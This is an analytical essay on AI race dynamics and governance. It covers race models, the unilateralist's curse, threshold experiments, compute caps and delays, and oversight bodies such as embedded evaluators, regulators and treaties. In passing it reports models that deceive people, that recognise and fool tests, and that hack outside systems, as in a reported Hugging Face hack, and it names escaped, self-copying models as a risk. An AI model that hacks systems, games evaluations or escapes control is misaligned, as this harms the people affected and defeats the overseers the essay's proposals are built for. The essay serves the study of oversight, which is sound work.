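| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them, and, to the researchers' surprise, more knowledge of capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, while a leader that can't see its rivals' progress has to weigh the chance that one is close against the chance that none are.

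As an exception, extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

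The paper doesn't discuss what happens when a team drops out, but its assumptions are enough to work this out. In the second row of the table, five teams all know each other's capabilities. If the leader stops, the next two teams are on average just as close together as the first two were, so the chance of disaster stays at 67%. If the runner-up stops instead, the chance falls to about 38%, because the leader's larger lead lets it be more careful. This is evidence against the idea that the leading developer can make everyone safer just by stopping. Stopping may still help if rivals were copying the leader's methods, which the model leaves out.

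The result about information is also relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to publish loss data. In the model, showing competitors where a company stands makes the race more dangerous, but the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs, so publishing the data could be worthwhile if the companies then agree on a common limit. If they don't, they will have told each other how close the race is and gained little.

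### Disagreement without rivalry

A dangerous run can also go ahead when no developer cares about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered people who all want the best for everyone and who can each take some action alone. If the action is harmful, most of them may see this, but one person who misjudges it can still go ahead. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that one of them will. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

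Suppose a planned run exceeds the safe limit by one standard deviation of the developers' judgement errors. If those errors follow a normal distribution, each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the run is safe. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%

If five careful developers are each right 84% of the time, the chance that at least one of them starts a run it shouldn't is more than 50%. A sixth developer would raise that chance to about 65%.

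Real developers don't judge independently, because they use many of the same benchmarks and outside testers. A model that recognises tests could fool several of them in the same way. If half the variance in their errors comes from shared causes, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to about 41%. If they all make exactly the same error, it falls to 16%. In those cases, however, all five go ahead and none is left to object, which makes the lower figure less reassuring.

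A shared bias is worse than shared random error. Every developer that has paid for chips would like to find that its run is safe. If this preference makes each of them underestimate the danger by half a standard deviation, each developer's chance of wrongly approving its run rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 84%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence, though people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. They could also require a larger safety margin when more developers could start the run. If each of the five developers approved a run only when it looked safe by at least one standard deviation, the chance that anyone would start the dangerous run would fall from 58% to 11%. If a run really were safe by that margin, there would still be a 97% chance that at least one developer would be willing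 to start it.

The developers could also vote and follow the result. With independent errors, a majority of the five would wrongly approve the dangerous run only about 3% of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who decided earlier that the work was a bad idea and never developed the ability to do it. Frontier developers are companies that chose to build powerful AI, so a vote among them would probably lean towards going ahead. It would also exclude nearly everyone who would suffer in a disaster.

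The obvious objection is that people who ignored their peers have often done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues admit this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past were often too deferential, so some extra boldness corrected for that.

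That defence of boldness is weak for training runs, because investors and competition already push developers to proceed. A better precedent is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which American microbiologists agreed to in mid-1974 and kept until the Asilomar conference the following February. But those scientists had no shareholders, and they lost much less from a delay of a few months than an AI company would.

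### Experiments with a known and an unknown danger point

A limit that everyone accepted in advance would deal with both rivalry and disagreement if people kept to it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested when people do so by having 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every player in the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

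The players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then chose how many chips to buy. Half the groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. The others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips.

When players knew the danger point, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the disaster, but none of the 20 groups avoided it when players didn't know the point. Sixteen of those groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and each of the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

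The incentives explain the collapse. If a group needs 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each, the last player can spend €6 on 15 chips or lose €15, so buying is in that player's own interest. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip in that range improves the group's chances by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the buyer: €0.15 from the better odds and the €0.05 that every chip pays each player. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, so everyone would gain if all of them bought more, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

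Of the players who knew the danger point, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but about four in five of those who didn't know it bought fewer. The second group's average pledge was slightly higher, so the pledges gave no warning of the shortfall.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then examined how precisely players need to know the danger point in order to cooperate. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range of possible danger points was wider than about 15.8 chips (the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip).

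| Possible danger point | Groups that made themselves completely safe |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |

Measurement may therefore have to become very precise before it improves cooperation at all. Even if a developer halved the uncertainty about which loss value or test score is dangerous, too much uncertainty might remain for developers to cooperate.

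These games had only one round of buying, but in a training run, better evidence may arrive partway through. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment closer to this. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player started with $40. If a group paid in less than a threshold amount, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

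The researchers counted how many groups had paid in at least $120. Of the groups that had known the figure all along, 90% had, compared with 30% of those that never received a warning, 40% of those given a vague warning ($84 to $156), and 70% of those given a precise one ($108 to $132). With ten groups in each condition, even the difference between 30% and 70% wasn't statistically significant, but the precise warning did significantly raise payments in the second half, so people can recover from a bad start. Yet only 20% of the groups with the precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although it would have cost each member just $22.

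These results apply only partly to AI developers. The players were mostly students with small sums at stake, and they all faced the same loss. None could gain by crossing the danger point first, as an AI company might, which suggests that real companies would cooperate less. But there are only a few frontier developers, they can talk for months instead of exchanging two numbers, and their safeguards can move the danger point.

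The finding about uncertainty probably matters most. Nobody knows the dangerous level of training compute to within a factor of ten, let alone 10%, and the dangerous level of loss is unknown too. The experiments suggest that fear of an unknown danger point won't keep competitors cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty that people control, such as the trade restrictions that enforced the treaty protecting the ozone layer. Developers could then respond to a fixed limit with a known penalty for crossing it, even if the real danger point stayed unknown.

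### Promises that depend on a rival

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* let the company lower its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI had to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay training also depend on what its competitors are doing.

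Such clauses are defensible when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict filters inconvenience honest customers and prevent little harm. The argument fails for loss of control, because a rival's model that might escape doesn't make a second such model safer. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

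These clauses can also reinforce each other. If every company may reduce its precautions to just above those of its least careful rival, that rival sets the standard for all of them. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. OpenAI's conditions slow the ratchet but rely on the company's own judgement of the overall risk.

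According to *Their principles*, OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". If several companies had made and kept this promise, there would have been fewer teams in the race and less enmity between them. But each company would have had to decide whether a rival was careful enough to help. OpenAI never had to act on the promise, and dropped it when it rewrote its principles in April 2026.

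### Shared data and a moving ceiling

The four biggest AI developers came closest to a common position on September 12, 2026, when they all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles to acting on it as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump, whose administration doesn't want to lose its lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would delay this while it worked on safety.

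Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver so that the companies can coordinate. Constantin noted that there is nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

By December, developers still had no common limit. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving but disagreed about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down. OpenAI had suggested a limit based partly on pretraining loss, while Anthropic wanted a broader set of measures.

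On November 30 OpenAI proposed a more general rule, to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Yicai describes this as a ceiling that would rise as safety methods matured, with developers having to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each new level of ability.

Developers may accept a movable ceiling more readily than a fixed one if they know what would raise it. A movable ceiling also puts the burden of proof on the developer. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how high the ceiling would be at first or who would decide when to raise it. If each company can raise its own ceiling once it trusts its safeguards, the ceilings will differ. The most optimistic company will then determine how fast the industry moves, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

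"Relative to people" also needs a definition. AI is already better than people at some kinds of mathematics and still worse at other work, so the result depends on which abilities count and how much weight each gets. The result also depends on whether the people in the comparison can use AI tools. If they can, better tools would make people more capable and could raise the ceiling without any improvement in safeguards.

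Many people doubted the companies' motives. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), whose title quotes a user hoping that Google will crush both companies, found few supportive replies to Amodei's and Altman's posts. One commenter thought that neither company wanted to compete with Google, open models or China until it became a federally protected monopoly. Online replies are poor evidence of public opinion, but the suspicion matters because a rival that sees a common limit as a commercial trick has little reason to accept it.

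### Limits that need no danger signal

Developers that can't agree on when AI becomes dangerous might still agree to cap the number of chips used for research, or to wait a set number of days before using a new model. The cap would apply to chips a company uses to develop new AI, not to those it uses to serve customers.

Both schemes avoid the main weakness found in the threshold experiments, because everyone knows in advance where the limit is. They also slow research into better methods, which a ban on large training runs would mostly not affect. But neither scheme responds to evidence about a particular model. A company could stay under its cap and still train a dangerous model, so it would need safety tests as well.

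The square-root rule in Cotra's model of AI research gives a rough idea of how strict a cap would have to be. If research speed depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, halving the compute reduces the speed by only about 29%:

√(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

Halving the speed of research requires cutting compute to a quarter of its original level. If better AI then multiplied labour by four, research would return to its original speed, so the cap on compute would have to tighten as AI improved.

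The harder problem is deciding what counts as research. A company runs its models to write training data, test new ideas and check for dangerous behaviour. It can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and some of the answers may later become training data. Exempting safety work gives a company a reason to describe its projects as safety work, but without an exemption the cap slows the work that the extra time is meant for.

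Companies would also disagree about how to share the burden. Suppose one uses 400,000 chips for research and another uses 100,000. A rule that halves everyone's research compute would leave the first company with four times as much as the second, while a flat cap of 100,000 chips would leave them equal. The leader will prefer the first rule and the others will prefer the second, even if they all want to slow down.

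The delay avoids some of these problems because it covers one new model for a fixed time. Amodei, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), describes AI's part in research as a spectrum. At one end is the use of AI to filter data and speed up the arithmetic on chips, which companies have done for years, and at the other is full recursive self-improvement. He proposes the wait of 60 to 90 days to draw a line between the two. According to InfoQ, he thinks even Anthropic's 14-day trial prevents the tightest loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends.

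Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, and his colleagues modelled how long different measures would delay a superhuman AI researcher and a later stage, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
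| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so the real delay would probably be shorter. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, during which its research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If this is roughly right, the stop that attracted the most attention in November slowed progress much less than a 14-day wait for every Anthropic model would.

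Lifland and Amodei disagree about which kind of limit should come first. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports that power but thinks caps on research compute are more promising, and notes that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgement calls while risk assessment is so immature. Amodei's approach could let a dangerous model through if the tests miss something, while a cap would also slow harmless research. Since current tests can't clearly show whether a model has crossed even the lower biological threshold, Lifland has the stronger case for the next year or two.

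### China and the case against a general pause

US rules would bind American companies but not their Chinese competitors. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw that if each country decides for itself, the country that judges an action most favourably will be the most likely to allow it. Opponents of a slowdown conclude that it would only give China the lead.

Amodei accepts part of this objection. He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so a long pause would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

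He does support pacing, which he distinguishes from halting training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have something to study. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with commitments by individual companies, then moves to coordination among democracies, and then to agreements with authoritarian governments where possible.

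The time the United States could gain by slowing down alone depends on its lead. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese developers keep working at their present speed. If the Americans stop completely, the lead is gone in nine months. If they work at half speed, it lasts 18 months, during which they make nine months' worth of progress. Either way, they gain nine months for safety work before China catches up. They would gain more if Chinese developers depended on American models and methods, because slower American progress would then slow China too. They would gain less if someone stole the methods that American companies were holding back.

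Lifland therefore thinks the decisive question is how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. He believes it will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If a few extra months were enough, as Amodei's emphasis on domestic rules seems to imply, the United States could manage alone. Amodei himself estimates a year or two, which falls between these positions and would use up a short lead.

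Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead, and look for ways to slow China down. The pause risks using up some of the lead before anyone knows whether China will negotiate. A shorter pause would use up less of it but send a weaker signal.

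AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic rules may be a good place to start, although in the group's own long-term scenario an international agreement comes before any serious domestic regulation. A country that had already capped research compute at home would know the rule's drawbacks and where companies find loopholes. It could also use the cap in international negotiations by offering to tighten or relax it.

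## Outside bodies that could issue or enforce a signal

Someone other than the developers needs to check that they comply with a limit on training, whether it comes from an industry agreement, a law or a treaty. This involves four jobs: seeing the developer's data, judging whether a run is too dangerous, announcing that judgement, and compelling the developer to stop. Different bodies can do different jobs, but a gap in one makes the others less effective. For example, an evaluator with full access to the data can't warn anyone outside the company if it isn't allowed to publish, and a regulator with the power to stop a run will probably act too late if it learns about problems only from news reports.

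### Who can do each job today

METR can examine frontier models, judge their risks and publish its findings, but only as far as developers let it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In May 2026, METR publicly wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, supported it.

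The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are government bodies that test some models before release. Both employ people who can recognise a dangerous ability, but they depend on developers' cooperation and can't order anyone to stop a training run.

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It can demand documents, examine a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Office should also learn of the largest runs early, because developers must notify the Commission when they foresee crossing the compute threshold. But it has little power over a developer that never offers a model in Europe, and a thief could take the weights before the model is on sale.

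In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The largest developers also send it regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models, but the companies judge the risk themselves. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

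New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the legislature had passed mandatory safety duties with penalties of up to $30 million, but the governor replaced most of the text with wording close to California's. The maximum penalty is now $3 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 40 minutes in the summer of 2026.

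The Frontier Model Forum publishes general guidance and collects information that its members choose to share. It doesn't issue verdicts on whether a particular member's model is too dangerous.

| Body | What it can see | Does it judge a model's danger? | What it announces | What it can compel | Reach over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and other independent evaluators | Whatever each developer agrees to show | Yes | Its findings, after redactions | Nothing | Can observe it if invited |
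| US and UK testing institutes | Whatever each developer agrees to show | Yes | Some results | Nothing | Only by agreement |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models, on demand | Yes | Can publish decisions | Safety measures, withdrawal from the European market | Early notice of large runs |
| California | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Relies mainly on developers | Yearly anonymised summaries, from 2027 | Compliance with reporting duties, through fines | Some information only |
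| New York, from January 2027 | Incident reports and safety frameworks | Relies mainly on developers | Limited | Compliance with reporting duties, through fines | Some information only |
| Frontier Model Forum | Whatever members share | General guidance only | Guidance | Nothing | None |

None of these bodies has explicit power to stop a training run. The EU comes closest, because a developer has less reason to finish training a model if it expects the AI Office to keep the model off the European market.

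### American control over releases

The US government has blocked already-trained models without a published rule. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the think tank Center for American Progress, describes what happened. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 barred its use to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On June 26, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release.

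In August the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such models but kept it private. Smaller developers objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A secret standard can still stop a release, but a company can't use a standard it doesn't know to decide whether a planned run is likely to produce a forbidden model.

Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back a critic's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the decision. Disclosure would also make each decision more useful as a warning, because other developers could see what had caused concern.

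These powers wouldn't necessarily stop training. Export controls restrict who can receive a model, so a company could keep one on its own computers and use it to build the next.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord covers frontier AI in general, despite its title. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

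Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
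- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

The mention of training puts a run within the auditor's remit before the model is released. But the Accord leaves the company's board to decide what happens next. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which training must stop, or gives the auditor power to stop it.

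The Accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The Accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

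On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them, but it would still have been judging its own company and would have faced no outside penalty for misjudging the risk.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

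Outside testers have usually examined a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A test of the final model also doesn't check the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but the history of the hack supports its argument.

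Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk directly to staff. They can therefore check whether a company kept a promise to pause, which they could not learn by testing the released model.

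Anthropic gave this access to six METR researchers in October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Six people can't follow the 30,000 or so agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic, so much of the researchers' value will come from checking whether the company's automated monitors work.

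METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These terms are stricter on Anthropic than those for METR's November assessment of research speed, which let the company redact any non-public information. METR responded to those redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see where the gaps were. In its spring report on four developers, METR found that redactions had removed little that mattered to its conclusions. Secrecy may therefore be a smaller problem for evidence about a model's behaviour than for evidence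 about how to train a better model, but most evidence about a planned run is of the second kind.

Outside evaluators' independence is harder to secure than their access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment. Accenture fits these criteria less well because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building evaluation capacity. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund evaluations and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

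Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR understaffed, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

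The last objection is the most serious. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, and they have the backing of a government agency. METR's public criticism in May shows that it can judge independently without such backing. But METR agreed with Anthropic in both May and November that the catastrophic risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR thinks a run should stop and Anthropic wants to continue.

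An evaluator without enforcement power could still have helped in May 2026, when the early signs of the Hugging Face hack didn't reach anyone at OpenAI who both understood them and could stop the run. An evaluator whose job was to report such incidents would have given the people in charge one more way to learn of them. A law could also require evaluators to tell a regulator.

### Amodei's proposed law and the charge of capture

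Amodei wants Congress to put five principles into law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and auditing, and allow embedded evaluators. A speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could build its successor. The fifth principle, pacing, would let the government block risky training when a model's abilities had gotten ahead of the safety work.

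The first three principles would help the government see and judge what AI companies do, and the other two would let it compel them to act. The principles go well beyond what the companies were proposing a few months earlier. By July, Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all wanted outside testing before a model reached the public, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They differed on what should happen after a bad result. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan did not let the evaluator block a release, while Anthropic proposed a system like aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse one.

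Blocking training is harder than blocking a release because officials have no model to test before pretraining. The law could make this easier by having them approve training one checkpoint at a time, as with the staged safety case described earlier. They would still need technical staff able to question the developer's argument, and few people outside the companies have seen a frontier run.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. The charge has some merit, because large companies can spread the cost of auditors and risk assessments over billions of dollars in revenue, and small rivals can't. The large companies also know most about the technology, so officials may end up adopting their tests and definitions, and eventually hiring their former employees.

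Other parts of Amodei's plan are evidence against the charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that wanted rules mainly for its own protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

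Congress could further reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying the costly duties only to frontier developers and letting people from outside the industry choose the tests. Leaving the companies to police themselves wouldn't avoid the problem, since they would then write their own rules.

### Plans for an agreement between countries

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. One suggested example was a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human control. Such a ban is fairly easy to agree on because it describes an outcome people don't want. But a developer needs to know before training whether a model is likely to copy itself this way, so each red line would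 also need a test and a safety margin.

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek this "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure and independent checks would help outsiders see and judge the evidence. The G20 is a useful place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. The compact could specify when a country ought to stop a run, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to force the country to stop.

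American policy is a large obstacle to anything stronger. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety shortly after a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two governments have made some progress, and Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help contain an escaped model, but its warnings about training runs would mostly come after the runs had already gone wrong.

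Scher and colleagues' draft treaty comes closest to covering all four jobs. It combines the compute limits and chip monitoring described earlier with a technical body to verify compliance. It also provides for inspections when one country suspects another of cheating, and for action against a country that refuses to comply.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows how a treaty can reduce the need for judgement. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test for. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors would then only have to show that the developer exceeded the limits, which is far easier than showing that the model was dangerous.

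That rule would forbid some harmless runs. Scher and colleagues also accept that their treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and perhaps expose sensitive information to inspectors. They support it anyway because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. Someone who doubts that premise has little reason to accept the treaty, and the inspectors could not settle the disagreement.

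### A panel that judges and an agency that inspects

People who want an international body for AI often have in mind something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses evidence, or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

Hundreds of scientists assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own and doesn't measure anyone's emissions. They attach agreed terms to their conclusions. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which gives them a chance to weaken it but also makes it harder for them to dispute the findings later.

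A similar panel for AI could assess how well laboratory tests predict real harm, or which abilities call for which safeguards. The International AI Safety Report already does some of this, and in 2025 the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Such panels can narrow disagreement about where to set a threshold. They can't say much about a particular run, because the evidence is private and changes too quickly. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and even its special report on 1.5°C of warming took almost three years from request to publication.

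The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and if the material is ready to use in one, it aims to detect that much missing within about a month. An equivalent agency for AI could count chips and check how long they ran, which would let it enforce a compute limit. It could perhaps also enforce a loss limit if it could run a shared test on each model. But it would have no comparable quantity to measure for an ability such as helping to design a pathogen.

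| Job | A panel like the IPCC | An agency like the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Published research | Declared sites and equipment |
| Judging | What the evidence shows about danger in general | Whether a country has kept to a fixed limit |
| Announcing | Periodic reports that governments approve | Findings on a particular country |
| Compelling | Nothing | Nothing directly; it can report a violation to the UN Security Council |

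Inspectors can also miss what a government hides. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, much of it outside the sites the IAEA had been checking. In response, countries agreed to broader inspection rights. Software is easier to hide than a uranium plant, so an AI agency would need broad inspection rights from the start, and employees who report a hidden training run would need protection.

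A correct warning doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop the violation. In 1993 the IAEA reported that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement, but no government was both able and willing to force the country to stop at an acceptable risk, and it tested a nuclear bomb 13 years later, in 2006. An AI agency would face the same problem if the offender were the United States or China, since each can veto Security Council action.

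The two institutions would work better together. A panel could advise on where to set a limit and when to move it, and inspectors could check whether developers were keeping to it. National governments would still have to enforce the limit on companies in their own territory, which is a reason for them to create that power even while international negotiations continue.

### Slow judgements and false alarms

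On November 5, METR published its review of the risk from the models that Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on July 15. The length of tasks that the best models can complete, called their time horizon, was doubling about every 110 days, so it could have doubled by the time the review came out. So even if the review was right about the July models, it gives limited reassurance about a training run that starts in November.

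Embedded evaluators should be faster because they don't have to negotiate access and learn their way around the company each time. Waiting for approval of redactions can still delay publication. It would help to let evaluators give their full judgement to the board and a regulator immediately, and publish the redacted version later.

Adding outside bodies makes a missed danger less likely but may produce more false alarms. Suppose two bodies each use the invented test from earlier, which flags 90% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. The table shows the results if their errors are independent and, as before, 2% of runs are dangerous.

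| Who can stop a run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Chance that a stopped run is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 90% | 10% | 15.5% |
| Either of two bodies | 99% | 19% | 9.6% |
| Two bodies, only if they agree | 81% | 1% | 62% |

In practice the two bodies' errors would be correlated, as developers' errors are, so the second opinion would add less than the table suggests. This is a reason to give the two bodies different evidence. For example, one could test the model and the other could examine the training records.

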